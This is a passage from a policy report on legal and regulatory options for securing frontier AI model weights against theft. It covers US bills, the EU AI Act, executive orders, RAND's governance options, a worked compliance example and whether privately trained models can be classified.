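Each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. The bill would also let the secretary of commerce suspend or restrict a model's development after finding an imminent catastrophic risk, and make any restriction conditional on "specified safeguards or security measures". The government could therefore stop a training run until the company improved its security.

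Eleven other bills drawn from the June draft passed the House Science Committee in July, but Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that none had reached the House floor by mid-September. Obernolte hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and thought the bills could be recombined for a vote in December. The act has not become law, and unfinished bills lapse when the new Congress begins in January 2027.

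Anthropic circulated its own bill, which Politico published in October 2026. In covering the dispute over the bill, The Next Web reported three main terms: evaluators would not need a licence, the government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk, and the bill would override some state laws. None of these terms would set a required level of security.

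### A duty to have adequate security

A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have required developers to put reasonable administrative, technical and physical cybersecurity protections in place before training a model above the bill's thresholds. The protections would have had to suit the risks, including those from "advanced persistent threats" (well-resourced attackers, often states). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people would use them.

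Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act requires an "adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the most capable general-purpose models, which it calls models with "systemic risk", and for their physical infrastructure. The Act presumes systemic risk once training has used more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American threshold. American companies have to comply if they place such a model on the EU market, but a company that kept a model for its own research might avoid the duty.

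The duty has applied since August 2025, but models that were already on the market have until August 2027. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3% of their worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum fine for a company with $50 billion in revenue is $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

The Act does not define "adequate", so companies look to the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice for guidance. Independent experts drafted the Code, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Following it is voluntary but gives a company a recognised way to show that it complies with the Act. Signatories to the Code's security chapter agree to write a "Security Goal" stating which attackers their protections should stop. The goal has to include insiders and outside attackers who don't work for a state.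 Each company decides which other attackers to expect, given what its models can do.

This minimum is close to RAND's SL3, which a March 2025 draft named but the final text does not. An appendix lists measures that serve the goal, such as encrypting weights, keeping a register of every place where they are stored, and having outside experts test the defences. The listed measures also include checking training data for signs of tampering, which addresses some threats that SB 53's clause on weights leaves out. A company may substitute other measures that achieve the same objectives, which partly addresses the concern that fixed lists of controls go out of date.

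The Code's security commitment covers a model's whole life, including training, although companies may phase in protections as the model becomes more capable. It exempts any model less capable than one whose weights anyone can already download, so a company can relax its protection of a model once a more capable open model is available.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon signed the whole Code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign. Meta still has to provide adequate security under Article 55, but it has to convince the Commission's AI Office of this by means other than the Code. Like anyone judging whether security is "adequate", the office needs people who can tell whether a company's defences are good or just well described. A signatory's detailed report on a model is also due only when the model goes on the market, which is late for security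 purposes.

### Standards attached to exports and contracts

In its last week, the Biden administration issued the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, an export rule covering AI chips and, for the first time, model weights. Companies would have needed a licence to send the weights of closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations to many countries. Cloud companies that wanted general permission to build large data centres abroad had to meet detailed requirements for cyber, physical and personnel security, including FedRAMP High, a federal cybersecurity baseline.

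This rule named a security standard, but applied it only to what left the country. A developer that trained its model in the United States and kept the weights there had no new security duty. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. In June 2026, it used export controls in another way, against two Anthropic models.

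The Pentagon can set security standards as a buyer. Section 1513 of the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026, the yearly law on defence policy, directs the Department of Defense to write a cyber and physical security framework for the AI it acquires. Ferraro (2026) writes in *CMMC For AI?* that the department must include the framework in procurement rules and in its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for assessing defence contractors. Companies that develop, store or host AI for the Pentagon would then have to comply to keep their contracts.

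The framework is unusually broad, covering source code, weights, and the methods, algorithms, data and software used to develop the AI, including the algorithmic insights that the state laws leave out. For highly capable systems, it must set strict requirements in line with the protections for national security systems.

Ferraro thought the Pentagon's buying power could turn its framework into a standard for the wider market. That probably depends on which copies of a model the framework covers. The Pentagon mostly buys versions of models that companies also sell to other customers. If the framework protects only the copy on military servers, a spy can steal the same weights from the company's commercial servers. A developer could also avoid the framework by turning down military work, although few have seemed eager to do so.

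Later defence proposals are more modest. The House version of the 2027 National Defense Authorization Act, passed on July 22, 2026, by 219 votes to 206, includes a programme for reporting AI incidents and vulnerabilities within the Defense Department (MeriTalk, *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*). In mid-October, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) still compared that version with one from a Senate committee. A bipartisan Senate bill would add reporting requirements for large AI contractors, but its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*).

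The National Security Agency (NSA) could help to write a standard, because it has more experience than most of both attack and defence. Congress.wiki's *Advanced Artificial Intelligence Security Readiness Act of 2025* (2025) describes a Senate bill that would have the agency publish guidance on threats to AI systems, with a classified annex if necessary. PYMNTS reported that the guidance would include ways to protect weights, limit insider threats and counter espionage. The guidance would not be binding, and the bill has not advanced since Senator Todd Young introduced it in November 2025.

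### Executive Order 14409

President Trump's order of June 2, 2026 is the main federal policy on frontier models and security, but it mostly concerns what the models can do to other people's computers. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), opens with a policy of protecting American intellectual property from theft by adversaries, but its operative sections contain no instructions for developers on how to do so.

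Section 2 covers defence against AI-assisted hacking. It gave agencies 30 days to prioritise protecting military and national security systems and to issue binding cybersecurity directives for civilian agencies. It also directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate finding software flaws and releasing fixes. The directives apply to federal agencies, and developers' participation in the clearinghouse is voluntary.

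Section 3 gave agencies 60 days to create a classified benchmarking process to measure models' hacking abilities and set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The threshold depends only on hacking ability, so a model that was excellent at designing biological weapons but poor at hacking would not qualify. Crossing the threshold does not make a model classified information, and the order gives its developer no new duty to guard it.

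Under the voluntary testing scheme in the same section, a developer can ask the government whether a model still in development qualifies. If it does, agencies can have access to it for up to 30 days before it goes to "other trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The developer and the government choose these partners together.

The order's only security terms for models apply to this access, which is subject to "appropriate" requirements for confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property, and to limits on use and disclosure. These requirements protect the company from leaks and misuse on the government's side. They are sensible, since the Congressional Research Service warned that gathering sensitive details about models in federal systems could make those systems a target, but they don't protect the developer's own servers. The order also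 doesn't specify whether agencies get the weights or can only send the model questions.

The section sets no minimum security requirement. Its disclaimer of mandatory licensing doesn't rule one out, because a rule could require developers to protect weights without requiring them to get permission to train. A separate section directs prosecutors to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers, which might deter some thieves but places no security duties on their victims.

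Three days later, President Trump issued a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, that addresses the problem more directly. It directs the secretaries of defence and energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to work with companies on securing data centres and advanced AI. According to the Congressional Research Service, this could include shared intelligence, joint testing and technical support. RAND thought developers would need this kind of help to reach SL5, but the memorandum does not require companies to reach any security level.

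The administration carried out much of the June order in private. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) reported in *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that the administration announced the clearinghouse, called Gold Eagle, on July 14, and that by late July it had given developers a draft of the testing framework but had not published it. Outsiders therefore can't check whether the administration asks for more security in the framework than in the order. Even if it did, developers could decline to take part.

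### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The accord asks each company for four layers of control: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to assess them independently, and an independent board committee to oversee all three.

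The agreement is voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding", but Mondaq's *Trump's AI Accord* pointed out that it sets no penalties, assigns no federal agency to supervise it and contains no technical standards for auditors. The agreement does acknowledge that it may make sense to turn the steps into law later.

Administration officials and the companies agreed on dates at a meeting in December. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire its outside auditor and announce how it will put the internal controls in place, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By January 31, 2027, each is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to have its board committee meet to review compliance.

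The accord's "internal controls" monitor models' "capabilities and alignment" during training and deployment "around areas like cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical threats", and stop models from hacking into systems or accessing them in unintended ways. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* quoted the passage. As worded, these controls do not include protecting weights. The passage treats cybersecurity as a kind of harm a model might do, alongside biological and chemical threats. The December statement used similar language about models' alignment and the systems they access, and did not mention theft.

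Restrictions on outgoing connections that stop a model from reaching outside systems also make it harder for the model or a human thief to copy its weights out. Because the phrase "areas like" leaves the list open, a company could also include weight security in its minimum standards and ask its auditor to test it. But a company could meet both deadlines without changing who can copy its weights.

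### How the duties compare

| Measure | Status in December 2026 | Binds developers? | Covers training? | Names a level of protection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Rescinded January 2025 | It required reports | Yes | No |
| Diffusion export rule (2025) | Abandoned May 2025 | Never enforced | No | Yes, for some data centres abroad |
| SB 53, California | In force | Yes | Partly | No, the company chooses |
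| RAISE Act, New York | Takes effect January 1, 2027 | From that date | Partly | No, the company chooses |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | In force, with fines since August 2026 | Yes | Yes, under the Code | "Adequate"; the Code lists attackers to stop |
| Defence authorisation act for 2026, section 1513 | Enacted; works through procurement rules | Pentagon contractors only | Yes, for AI the Pentagon acquires | In line with national security systems |
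| FRONTIER Act | Not enacted | It would | Partly | A regulator could set one |
| Executive Order 14409 (2026) | In force | No | No | No |
| White House Accord (2026) | Signed; deadlines December 31 and January 31 | No | Yes, for model behaviour | No |

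## How a binding minimum standard could be set, checked and enforced

The FRONTIER Act would leave the required level of security to an under secretary of commerce. Whoever sets it also has to decide which developers must meet it and from when, how to word the rule, who checks compliance, and what happens to a company that fails. The record of binding security rules for chemical plants, nuclear reactors and hospitals offers useful evidence on most of these questions.

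### Which developers, and from when

The standard could apply to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers have to plan their computing power in advance, so a regulator can ask about it before training starts. A model's dangerous abilities would be a more direct trigger, since they are the main reason for protecting it, but *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) pointed out that people often discover them only after the model has been trained or even released. By then, someone may have stolen it. A high computing threshold would also exempt almost all developers, and Belfield thought regulators could concentrate on five to ten companies.

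Computing power becomes a worse measure of danger every year, as models need less of it to reach a given level of performance. Executive Order 14110 adopted a threshold of 10²⁶ operations in October 2023. If the computing power needed has kept halving every eight months, a model that took 10²⁶ operations to train then would take about 4 × 10²⁴ three years later, and a fixed threshold would miss it. Belfield nevertheless expected the threshold to rise, so that it would keep covering only a few of the largest models.

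Whether the law's threshold should rise or fall over time depends on the law's purpose. If the purpose is to keep a particular ability from thieves, such as help with designing a virus, legislators would lower the threshold as methods improve, at least until anyone can download a model with that ability. If the purpose is to protect models far more capable than those anyone can download, legislators would raise it.

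The FRONTIER Act goes by revenue and AI spending instead. Accountants can verify both, and start-ups are spared the paperwork, but the law would also miss a small company that trained a highly capable model on rented chips. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines frontier AI by capability, without fixed numbers, and its boundary moves as the technology does. That works for a research report, but a company about to start training needs to know whether the law applies to it. A sensible law would probably use computing power to decide who has to register, and tests of the model to decide how much protection it needs. Capability thresholds that call for new safeguards are already common in the 12 developers' policies compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*.

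Some cloud companies also hold model weights, and a law that binds only developers would leave those companies out. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* argued in October 2026 that governments should also require the companies that host and run models to secure the systems they control.

The security duty has to begin before training, since thieves can take partly trained weights. Belfield proposed phasing in the requirements. Developers would first notify the government of a planned training run. Later they would submit a structured argument that the run is acceptably safe, including details of their information security, and eventually they might need approval. Rocket launches and some high-risk biology experiments already need advance approval.

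Several recent proposals would also impose requirements before or during training. Amodei's outline for legislation includes mandatory risk assessments before training, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Australia's government announced in November 2026 that it would require security controls at every stage of development and deployment, but it had given no thresholds or start date, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026). Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, suggested that Congress could require companies to prevent theft of their weights before they train more powerful models. Taken literally, that would stop all training, because no company can prove that its weights are impossible to steal. The law would have to specify which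 attackers a company must be able to stop.

### What other industries' rules show

In the RAND study *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) looked for lessons in existing American security regimes. Their cases cover chemical plants, the electricity grid, nuclear power, health records, payment cards, cloud services for federal agencies, and two sets of rules for government contractors. (They count seven cases but list these eight.) Between January and March 2025, they also interviewed 17 people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity, mainly about which security measures developers find hard and where the government could help. Few of the interviewees worked at an AI developer, and some federal experts were reluctant to take part while the administration was changing.

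The study concluded that a regime needs four elements: a capable body in charge, clear security requirements, a way to verify compliance, and a way to enforce it. Regimes weak in one of these had more security gaps.

The electricity industry had a body that set standards but had no legal power to enforce them, and some companies didn't fully follow them. Congress made such standards mandatory in 2005, after the grid's largest blackout. The health department had legal power over health records but too few staff to use it. It lost 30% of its investigative staff between 2010 and 2023, while incidents and complaints rose, and at one point it had only 60 investigators for more than a million organisations.

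The evidence most relevant to AI concerns verification. The Pentagon used to let contractors certify their own cybersecurity. In 2019, auditors checked a sample of contractors and found that they had not consistently implemented the required controls, even though they had promised to comply. Some lacked multifactor authentication, which is expected at SL1 on RAND's scale. The Pentagon now requires outside assessments for many contracts. Frontier developers may do better at certifying themselves because they have far more money and expertise than a typical small contractor, but their promise to comply would not guarantee that they had.

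Regulators rarely use their harshest penalties. Most regimes give a company time to correct a failure and reserve fines or the loss of a licence for serious or repeated violations.

### Writing the rule

A rule can list the measures a company must take or state the result it must achieve. Lists are easier to follow and enforce. One security manager told Mitch and colleagues that the rules for handling classified information were easier to comply with because they were unambiguous. Other interviewees found such rules too rigid, and one security expert complained that companies complete the checklist and assume they are secure.

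The Department of Homeland Security used the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards to prevent theft and sabotage at high-risk chemical sites. More than 89 million Americans live or work within two miles of such a site. The rules applied only to sites holding certain quantities of dangerous chemicals. Each of these sites had to meet 18 performance standards, covering areas such as theft, access and computer security, but could choose how to meet them. A university with a chemistry laboratory could control access to one building, whereas a fixed rule might have required it to fence the whole campus.

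Each site assessed its own weaknesses and wrote a security plan. Department auditors worked with the site on the plan and judged whether it was good enough. If a site couldn't meet a standard in the usual way, it could propose another measure that achieved the same result.

An official review in 2020 found that the department had not updated the programme's cybersecurity guidance in more than a decade, and some sites thought it no longer applied to them. The programme's legal authority then expired in 2023, so the department could no longer enforce the standards. Neither failure had much to do with how the standards were worded. An AI law could avoid both problems by requiring a yearly review of its guidance and having no expiry date, though a year between reviews may still be too long given how quickly AI is changing the cost of an attack.

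Nuclear regulation gives the government more power, because nobody may operate a reactor without a licence. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) publishes draft rules for comment and estimates what they would cost operators. Its rules have long defined a "design basis threat", the attackers a plant must be able to fight off, and a 2005 law required the agency to stage mock attacks at each plant at least every three years. Operators report performance figures and any event that could compromise security, and the NRC focuses inspections on plants with repeated or serious problems. It can change, suspend or revoke a licence, and it publishes violations and fines.

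Mitch and colleagues describe no failure of nuclear security comparable to the chemical programme's lapse. This is only weak evidence that the nuclear regime works, because they had little public data on how secure the sites in any of their cases are. The design basis threat would be easy to adapt to AI. For instance, a law could require developers above some threshold to be able to stop an OC4 operation, and have government hackers test whether they can.

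Senate negotiators were considering a looser standard in September 2026. Developers would have a "duty of care", and the commerce secretary could ask for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). If the standard doesn't name an attacker that developers must defend against, a company and the secretary could disagree for years about what is reasonable.

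Mitch and colleagues favour combining a fixed list of basic measures with required results for defence against states. Someone still has to write the list. Mitch and colleagues relied on future standards from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the government's technical standards body, while IAPS's *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* asked NIST or the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, for a detailed catalogue of controls. The SL5 Standard is another possible rulebook for the strictest tier. In Britain, the AI Security Institute wants to develop best practice that could later inform formal standards, but its *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says the institute does not intend to impose requirements.

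### A hazard scale for models

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026) proposes sorting models into hazard levels, each with its own required safeguards. It borrows the idea from the Department of Energy's hazard categories for nuclear facilities and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's biosafety levels for work with pathogens. The short document names no author or organisation, so it is unclear who wrote it. It reads like a political platform and ends with a call to act before a near miss becomes a disaster.

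NIST, the national laboratories, and the defence, intelligence and health agencies would together set the levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, and the agencies would test them against real incidents. Federal examiners would work inside the companies that develop the most advanced models, with full access to facilities and models. While a model is still in development, the examiners would check that its safeguards suit its level and protect it from theft and misuse.

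Assigning a security level is harder for a model than for nuclear material or a pathogen. Inspectors can weigh nuclear material, and laboratories usually know which virus they are working with, but a model's level would depend on abilities that nobody can measure until training is well under way. The agencies would have to assign a provisional level based on the planned computing power and revise it as test results came in. The developer would have to be ready to increase security during training.

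The framework is also incomplete on enforcement. Its penalties apply to companies that hide or recklessly ignore risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work. It does not describe what happens when an examiner finds that a commercial model is poorly protected.

### Who inspects

Brundage (2026) argued in a paper on auditing that outsiders have no reliable way to judge whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. Checking those claims requires an inspection inside the company, and a company that picks and pays its own inspector has some influence over the findings. Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with developers so that developers will keep working with them. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) reported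 this testimony and a suggestion from an expert panel convened by Governor Newsom that California should license auditors and consider assigning them to companies itself.

Embedded federal examiners would depend less on the company's money and would notice changes between audits, but they might become friendly with the people they inspect. Each examiner with full access is also another person a spy could recruit, so examiners would need at least as much vetting as the developer's own engineers.

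No single kind of inspector can check everything. Private auditors can check that a company keeps a complete list of its copies of the weights, but few can imitate a foreign intelligence service. Mitch and colleagues would have test attacks run by the National Security Agency or the government's civilian cybersecurity agency, which already offer them free to defence contractors.

### RAND's four options

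Mitch and colleagues worked out three possible regimes and a fourth option without binding rules.

Under the strictest option, Congress would create an AI Safety and Security Institute in the Commerce Department, with power to set standards, inspect and fine developers, and suspend their work. The second option would extend FedRAMP, the scheme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, to AI developers. A developer would choose an accredited assessor, and agencies could use its models only while its authorisation was valid, for example for two years. Under the third, developers would form a consortium that certified its members, could suspend or withdraw their certification, and could publish summaries of violations. The fourth would rely on self-regulation, with government help such as shared intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting.

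| Option | Who has to comply | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Success in keeping industry's burden low |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Every developer of high-risk models | High | High | Low |
| Authorisation for federal use | Developers that serve federal agencies | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry-led certification | Developers that join | Medium-low | Medium-low | High |
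| Self-regulation with government help | Nobody | Low | Low | High |

These ratings are the researchers' judgements about incentives, informed by the case studies but not by measurements. The researchers acknowledge that there is too little public data to establish which kind of regime produces the best security. The compliance ratings are the most convincing because they follow largely from who has to take part. The study gives no cost estimates for its burden ratings, which are not quite consistent. It rates industry certification "high" for keeping the burden low in one place and calls its burden "moderate" in another.

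The security ratings give more weight to a regime's coverage than to the strength of its standards. The government-enforced regime gets the top rating for defending against states, although its standards aim for roughly SL3 to SL4. The federal-use regime is rated only "medium", but it would require the equivalent of SL5 for models that handle Secret or Top Secret data. A government that cared most about a few models of military value might reasonably prefer the federal-use regime.

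The federal-use regime also needs no new law, only a White House policy memorandum and changes to purchasing rules. The government-enforced regime needs Congress to pass a law. Wiblin reported that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats from January 2027. Overriding a presidential veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so up to 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators would have to join them. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that President Trump has encouraged "self-policing" by the industry. But Wiblin thought that a requirement to stop the theft of model weights could win votes from both parties.

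### One developer under the government-enforced regime

In this example, an invented company called Tern, with revenue of $600 million a year, plans a training run of 3 × 10²⁶ operations. Tern's costs are also invented, but the procedures and penalties are examples given by Mitch and colleagues. They did not specify whether approval has to come before training, so this example assumes that it does.

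Tern first spends an afternoon registering through a secure website, where it gives the estimated number of operations, the type of model and the source of its chips. Anything above 10²⁶ operations falls in the top tier, so Tern must then assess the weaknesses in its systems, buildings, staffing and suppliers and write a security plan. This takes four months, and carrying out the plan costs $60 million.

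The institute then reviews the plan. Suppose this takes 60 days, while Tern pays $2 million a day to rent chips for the training run. If the chips sat idle, the delay would cost $120 million, twice as much as the security work. Tern could reduce this loss by running smaller experiments on the chips or submitting its plan earlier. But a legal time limit on the review might save Tern more money than weaker standards would.

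Once training begins, Tern submits regular network scans and a quarterly report, and must report any serious incident within 72 hours. Six weeks later, government testers log in with an ordinary engineer's account and find a copy of the half-trained weights on a server Tern uses for evaluations. The institute calls this a critical failure and gives Tern 30 days to fix it.

Tern deletes the copy within an hour, but it takes 45 days to find all the other copies and rebuild the evaluation software to work without them. Tern would have paid nothing if it had met the deadline. Because it is 15 days late, it could be fined $10 million plus $5 million a day, or $85 million in total. The study suggests capping fines at a fixed share of revenue, such as 2%, which would limit Tern's fine to $12 million.

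The institute can also halt training. Halting it for the 15 days would cost Tern $30 million in idle chips and put it two weeks behind its competitors. A company with $50 billion in revenue would have a cap of $1 billion and so would owe the full $85 million, but that is less than 0.2% of its annual revenue. Developers of either size would probably worry more about the halt than the fine. Belfield similarly suggested letting companies accumulate large numbers of advanced chips only if they comply.

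### Objections

Small companies often struggle with security rules. Many firms with fewer than 50 employees told earlier researchers that the Pentagon's requirements kept them out of defence work, and small medical practices found it hard to complete the required risk assessments. Mitch and colleagues propose three tiers to address this, but even in the lowest, which covers models trained with fewer than 10²³ operations, developers would have to register and meet the basic list of controls. The study suggests those controls could match SL3. If so, a university group with a small model would need protection against organised crime. A law about frontier models could leave that tier out. The middle tier is also questionable because it would include GPT-4, which took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations by Belfield's figures and which newer models have long since overtaken.

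The cost of compliance for the large developers is unknown. IAPS's *After Mythos* proposed a small pilot of secure facilities for running models, to test whether advanced security measures are feasible and what they cost. Running the pilot before the strictest standards take effect would cost much less than writing those standards without this information.

The government may not have enough people who understand these systems. When FedRAMP fell behind with its approvals, some agencies used cloud services that it had not approved. But AI regulators would have few companies to watch. The 60 investigators who were too few for health care would be enough to assign six to each of ten frontier developers. Their skills would matter more than their number, and they would have to turn down much better-paid jobs at the companies they inspect.

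Box-ticking is a risk under any regime. Mitch and colleagues hope that an industry consortium would encourage more genuine commitment than a government regulator, since its members would write the rules themselves. However, when the payment card industry set its own standard, companies with serious security holes received certificates. Independent tests showed that some of the automated scanners used to check compliance missed known weaknesses. Test attacks help more than changing who runs the scheme, because they show whether an attacker can get in even when the paperwork is complete.

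A developer might also move its training abroad. That would be slow and expensive, since frontier training needs huge data centres, large supplies of electricity and chips that few companies make. A country can also apply its rules to companies that operate in its market, wherever they train, as the EU does and as Australia plans to do for every frontier company. Competition from companies already abroad is a more serious concern. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict rules could slow American developers and help competitors in China, which may not face similar rules. The size of that disadvantage would depend largely on how long a review like Tern's takes and how much the required security slows researchers' daily work.

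## Whether the law allows a privately trained model to be classified

Unlike a minimum security requirement, classification would transfer control of a model from the company to officials. American law mostly doesn't let officials classify a model that a company trained with its own money. The general classification rules cover only information that the government owns, produces or controls. The laws that impose secrecy on private work cover narrow subjects, chiefly nuclear technology and patent applications.

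### The ownership condition in Executive Order 13526

The 2009 order on classification is still in force. The head of the Information Security Oversight Office (ISOO), which oversees the system, wrote in ISOO's *Reforming the "Court of Last Resort" for Declassification Decisions* (2026) that the order defines the current rules. Under the Obama administration's text, an official may classify information only if four conditions all hold:

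1. The official has the authority to classify.
2. The government owns the information, produced it or had it produced, or controls it.
3. The information concerns one of eight listed subjects.
4. The official can reasonably expect unauthorised disclosure to damage national security, and can identify or describe the damage.

A frontier model could easily meet three of these conditions. Many officials have the authority to classify information. The listed subjects include "scientific, technological, or economic matters relating to the national security". It is also easy to describe the damage that would result if a hostile state stole a model that excels at hacking.

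Ordinary private weights fail the ownership condition. The company's engineers produced them on computers that the company owns or rents, and the government may not have a copy. Regulating the export of weights should not count as government "control" of them, because officials could then also classify other regulated information, such as drug formulas and bank records, and the condition would exclude very little.

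The order allows officials to classify a collection of unclassified facts if the facts reveal something new when put together. A language model trained on public text sounds a lot like such a collection, but the collection has to meet the same four conditions. The order also forbids classifying information to restrain competition. It protects basic research "not clearly related to the national security" from classification, which might prevent officials from classifying some algorithmic insights.

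A president could delete the ownership condition, since it comes from an executive order, but executive orders mainly instruct the government. A company that had signed no contract or nondisclosure agreement would not have agreed to keep its weights secret, and prosecutors would need a statute to punish it for publishing them. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal study of how the government could constrain dangerous AI, also concludes that the authority has to come from Congress.

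### How weights could come under government control

The government can meet the ownership condition by hiring a company to train or adapt a model. The company then produces the new weights for the government, so officials can classify them. If the company adapted a commercial model, the original stays unclassified, even if the two files are nearly identical.

Buying access to a model probably isn't enough to let the government classify it. President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, June 2026) told agencies to make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company could disable or materially change an AI system the military depends on without federal approval. Such a contract clause lets the government block changes to the system, but it doesn't let the government decide which of the company's engineers may access the weights.

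Officials would also have good reason to treat a privately trained model's weights as classified if the model was trained on classified documents, because it might repeat parts of them. A developer is unlikely to train a commercial model on such documents by accident. In March, ISOO (2026) reminded agencies that their staff may not enter classified information into AI systems connected to the internet or to other unaccredited environments.

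The government can classify its own findings about a model more easily than the model itself. It produces the results of the classified hacking tests under the June 2026 executive order, so a company could own an unclassified model and be legally barred from telling customers how the model scored.

A complete takeover of a developer would meet the ownership condition at once. The government would need the owners' agreement and money from Congress to buy the company, or legal authority to seize it. In 1952, during the Korean War, the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of steel mills because Congress had not authorized it.

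A company that thought officials had wrongly classified its model could challenge the decision, first within the agency and then before an interagency panel. According to ISOO, that panel had more than 1,200 appeals waiting in August 2026, over half of them because agencies had missed their own deadlines, so a model could be obsolete before its owner got an answer. The order's default term of secrecy is ten years, which is far too long for most models, but an official can choose an earlier date or an event, such as the release of an equally capable open model.

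### Nuclear secrets and the Progressive case

The Atomic Energy Act can restrict information regardless of who owns it. The Department of Energy's *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018), the regulation that implements the Act, defines Restricted Data as "all data" on the design, manufacture or use of nuclear weapons; the production of special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium); and the use of that material to produce energy. The definition excludes data that the government has declassified. Lawyers call the rest "born secret" or "born classified". *'Born Classified'* (Goodale, 1979) explains that the government doesn't have to show that anyone classified the information or leaked it.

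The department applies this broad definition more narrowly. It presumes that basic science, including mathematics and engineering, is unclassified. Officials may not classify new information if they have significant doubt that it needs to be secret. Only the secretary or deputy secretary of energy can classify private work, and the department must then publish a notice, though it can leave out the details.

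The doctrine's best-known court test came in 1979, when the magazine *The Progressive* planned to publish Howard Morland's article on how a hydrogen bomb works. Morland had interviewed scientists and Energy Department employees and said that all his information was public. The government asked a federal court in Wisconsin to block publication. Courts start from a heavy presumption that such an order, called a prior restraint, violates the First Amendment.

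Judge Warren granted a preliminary injunction anyway (*United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, 1979). He found concepts in the article that he could not find in public sources, and noted that choosing and combining the right facts had taken skill. He doubted that the article was a do-it-yourself guide, but thought it might help a medium-sized country get the bomb sooner. He reasoned that wrongly ruling against the magazine would infringe its freedom, while wrongly ruling against the government might help cause a nuclear war.

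He also had to explain why the case differed from the Pentagon Papers case, in which the Supreme Court let newspapers publish a classified history of the Vietnam War in 1971. That history described events at least three years old, and no specific statute banned its publication. The Atomic Energy Act specifically bans disclosing Restricted Data with reason to believe that doing so will injure the United States or help a foreign nation.

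The government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the article ran in November, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)*. The appeal ended on October 1 with a one-word decision, "dismissed" (US Court of Appeals, Seventh Circuit, *United States v. Progressive, Inc*, 1979). No higher court decided whether the born-secret doctrine is constitutional, and one trial judge's preliminary injunction doesn't bind other courts.

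### Nuclear information inside a model

Morland got into trouble for combining scattered facts, which language models also do well. Zhang and Henderson argued in *AI "Born Secret"?* that a model's instructions for building a nuclear weapon could be Restricted Data even if the model pieced them together from public sources. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* makes a similar argument about export rules, which cover certain technical information whether a person or a model wrote it.

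Zhang and Henderson distinguished between the weights of open and closed models. Weights that anyone can download might be born secret if users can extract nuclear secrets from them, because the developer can't reliably filter an open model's output. If the developer keeps the weights private and filters the answers, perhaps only the answers would be secret.

This distinction makes sense for customers but not for theft, since a thief who copies closed weights can run them without the filters. It would also be hard to apply. Zhang and Henderson suggested that perhaps only the weights attributable to the nuclear information would be secret, but a model's knowledge is usually spread across many weights that it also uses for other things. Officials would probably have to treat the whole file as secret or none of it. A court would also first have to agree that weights count as "data concerning"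 a bomb design even though nobody can read the design in them.

A developer could also face criminal liability if it had reason to believe its model's answers would injure the United States. Zhang and Henderson thought prosecutors might use companies' own published warnings about nuclear risks as evidence. This would give developers a reason to publish fewer warnings.

In 2024, Anthropic and federal officials tested whether Claude would reveal sensitive nuclear information (Axios, *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, 2024). If a future test found that a model did, the energy secretary could try to classify its weights under the Atomic Energy Act. But the developer could then retrain the model without the nuclear material, and the Act would no longer apply. The Act also would not cover a model that could hack into any bank but contained no information about nuclear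 technology.

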